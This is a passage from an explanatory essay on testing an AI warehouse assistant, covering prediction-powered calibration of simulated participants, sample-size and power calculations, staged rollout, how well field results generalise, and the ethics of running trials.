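B succeeds in 140 of the 200 rounds with workers (70%) and in 168 of the 200 simulated rounds (84%). The mean difference is −14 points, so the corrected estimate is 86 − 14 = 72%.

The result is disappointing in one way. The 72% has a standard error of 3.3 points, while the 70% from the workers alone has one of 3.2, so the company could have ignored its 10,000 simulated rounds and done slightly better. The simulation predicts individual rounds too poorly for the full correction to help. A refined method, prediction-powered inference, therefore gives the simulation a weight, `λ`, that depends on how well it predicts:

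`θ = human mean − λ × (simulated mean on the pairs − simulated mean on the large sample)`

Setting `λ` = 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting `λ` = 0 leaves out the simulation. The best weight here is about 0.45, which gives an estimate of 70 − 0.45 × (84 − 86) = 70.9%, with a standard error of 3.0 points. That is as precise as a test with about 231 workers instead of 200.

A gain of this size is typical so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, or about 13% more than the study had collected. Another project gained up to 14%. Better models may raise these figures, but people often answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how well any model can predict them.

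The correction also depends on several assumptions:

- The paired requests and the large sample come from the same mix of requests. If the company tests workers only on easy requests, it will subtract too little.
- The human results come from the people it wants to know about. Pairs from students correct the simulation towards students, not storeroom workers.
- Nobody trained the model on the paired results, since it would then look more accurate than it is.
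- The paired sample is large enough to estimate the error. The method removes bias on average over many samples, but a single small one can still mislead.

To estimate the effect of asking, the company needs pairs for both assistants, because the simulation may overstate the performance of one more than the other. If the workers did the paired tasks in a laboratory, calibration gives their average in a laboratory and cannot account for the effects of the noise or the waiting driver.

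Hullman and colleagues caution that by the time researchers have enough human data to estimate the simulation's error well, they may have enough to answer their question without it. Calibrating the simulation against human data makes most sense where each human result is expensive and a small gain in precision matters, as in some health research. Otherwise, the simulation is probably more useful for choosing what to test. Researchers can try many designs on simulated people and test the most promising on real ones, although some of these will fail because the models tend to show effects too often.

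### What a smaller effect costs

Trials become much larger when the real effect is smaller than the simulated one. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, with a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it does not. For two success rates, `p1` and `p2`, the number of people in each group is roughly:

`n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²`

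The 7.85 follows from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. If each person makes one request, the company needs:

| Success with A | Success with B | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | about 80 |
| 60% | 70% | about 355 |
| 60% | 65% | about 1,470 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample size the trial needs, because sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. The last row uses the 5-point gain that the company estimated by applying the transport formula to its own mix of requests.

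A company that trusts the simulated gain of 20 points will recruit 80 people per group. If the true gain is 10 points, a trial of that size has only about a 27% chance of a significant result. If the result is not significant, the company may conclude that asking does not work, when the trial was too small to tell. A significant result would overestimate the gain, because the measured gain has to be at least about 15 points to be significant in a trial that small.

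Several requests from the same worker provide less information than the same number from different workers, because a worker who explains one request badly tends to explain others badly too. Suppose each worker makes 20 requests and the correlation between the results of any two requests from the same worker is 0.1. The company then needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many requests as it would if all requests were independent. To detect the 5-point gain, it would need about 213 workers per group instead of 74.

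Researchers can find such problems before recruiting anybody. In the blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman suggests using language models to simulate data under different assumptions about the size and variability of an effect. The model doesn't have to imitate people well for this, because the researchers only want to know what their planned trial could detect.

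### Introducing the assistant in stages

A company does not have to choose between a screen experiment and giving the assistant to everybody. It can let the assistant into the storeroom gradually:

1. The assistant listens to real requests and records what it would ask or fetch, but does nothing. Workers look through a sample and mark the mistakes.
2. A few volunteers use it for harmless requests, with a supervisor nearby. The company watches for interruptions, confusion and requests that it had not thought of.
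3. The company randomly assigns A or B to different shifts or teams and measures correct deliveries, time and complaints.
4. If B does well, the remaining teams receive it in a random order. Teams that are still waiting serve as the comparison group.
5. The company keeps measuring for several months after the last team has started.

The first stage is cheap and safe, but it cannot show how people respond to the assistant's questions, because the assistant doesn't ask any until the second stage. The second stage has too few people to measure a small gain, so the company should use it to find faults and use the third stage to measure the size of the effect.

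If the company assigned workers individually, somebody with Assistant A might start to describe objects more fully after hearing a colleague answer B's questions. This would make A look better and hide part of B's benefit. Assigning whole shifts avoids this problem, which separate participants in a laboratory do not have. But workers on the same shift share a manager and the same deliveries, so the company needs more workers than it would if it could assign each one separately.

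For each stage, the team should write down what would make it stop or go back to an earlier stage. A rule such as "stop if workers switch the assistant off on more than one shift in ten" is easier to follow before people grow attached to the project.

The last stage is needed because people adapt. They may learn to leave out details that B will ask about anyway, as in the earlier example, or get tired of its questions. They may also improve. In the customer-support study, agents who had used the AI system kept some of their gains during outages, which suggests that they had learned from its advice. Once every team has B, the company has no comparison group. To keep a comparison, it could leave a few teams on A for longer or switch B off for randomly chosen weeks.

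### Field results are local too

Defenders of the laboratory often reply that field results may not generalise either, because participants such as card-show dealers or 16 open-source developers are not typical of all sellers or the whole software industry. Kessler and Vesterlund cite a fundraising experiment that List himself ran with David Lucking-Reiley. Contributions rose nearly sixfold when the organisers announced that they already had 67% of their target instead of 10%. Few people would expect the same increase in every campaign.

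Gneezy and Imas add that field experiments are often tied to one situation, which makes them harder to repeat and to compare with other settings. They recommend "lab-in-the-field" studies, which take a controlled task to the people and places of interest. For example, the company could run the original screen experiment on a tablet in its break room, which would reach the people of interest while keeping the 12 objects and the fixed vocabulary.

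Large replication projects support the objection. They show that effects can vary by site and by design, and even a good field trial tests only one design at one site. List describes a project that retested 28 psychological effects at 36 sites, where an effect could appear at most sites and be absent at others. In another project, teams designed their own experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally, and the true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the typical sampling error.

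However, how widely a field result applies depends on where the trial was run. If the company runs the trial in its own storeroom, with its own workers and ordinary deliveries, it only needs to generalize the result to later months. Applying a result from somebody else's warehouse requires the same kinds of assumptions about effect modifiers and overlap as applying a simulated result, though usually fewer of them, because the other warehouse already has noise, impatient drivers and unlisted goods. But a simulation built from the company's own records might resemble its storeroom more closely in some respects, such as the mix of requests.

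Several smaller trials in different places can be more useful than a large trial in one place. If asking helps in eight warehouses of different kinds, the managers of a ninth have good reason to try it. If it helps in four and hurts in four, the companies can look for a feature that distinguishes the two groups, and perhaps return to the laboratory to test whether changing only that feature changes the result.

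### When a field trial would be wrong

The experiments that best avoid the effects of scrutiny are also the hardest to justify, because nobody in them has agreed to take part. The risk to List's dealers was small, but an assistant that records what workers say all day puts them at greater risk because it could reveal who makes mistakes. The company can tell workers what it records and that it is comparing two versions of the assistant, without telling them which result it expects. Some will behave differently because they know about the study, but this may wear off over several months.

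Consent is also less free at work than in a laboratory, because workers may worry about what their manager will think if they refuse or leave. Having an outside researcher collect the data and give the company only group results would reduce that pressure. The study also affects customers, and nobody can ask each of them for consent before a delivery, so the company should start with orders where mistakes are easy to fix.

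Withholding an assistant can be as difficult as providing one. Developers in METR's study did not want to do some tasks without AI, and doctors might object to a comparison group if they already believed that an assistant saved lives. A trial is easiest to defend while people still have good reason to be unsure which option is better. After that, researchers can introduce the assistant gradually in random order, so that everybody at least gets it eventually.

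Some claims are too dangerous to test directly. Researchers cannot ethically let beginners try to make a biological weapon to find out whether a language model helps them. Hong and colleagues instead used laboratory tasks that resembled parts of such work, so any conclusion about the real danger depends on how close the resemblance is. Researchers also cannot leave a suicidal person alone with an untested chatbot. They can study invented conversations first, then run a trial in which trained staff approve every reply before it is sent, but each safeguard makes the trial less like the use they want to study.

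Even an acceptable trial may be too short to show that serious accidents are rare. If the assistant handles 300 deliveries without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of deliveries. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 deliveries without a serious accident. It is unlikely to wait that long before introducing the assistant, so it should keep heavy and fragile goods out of the assistant's reach until the assistant's record justifies including them.
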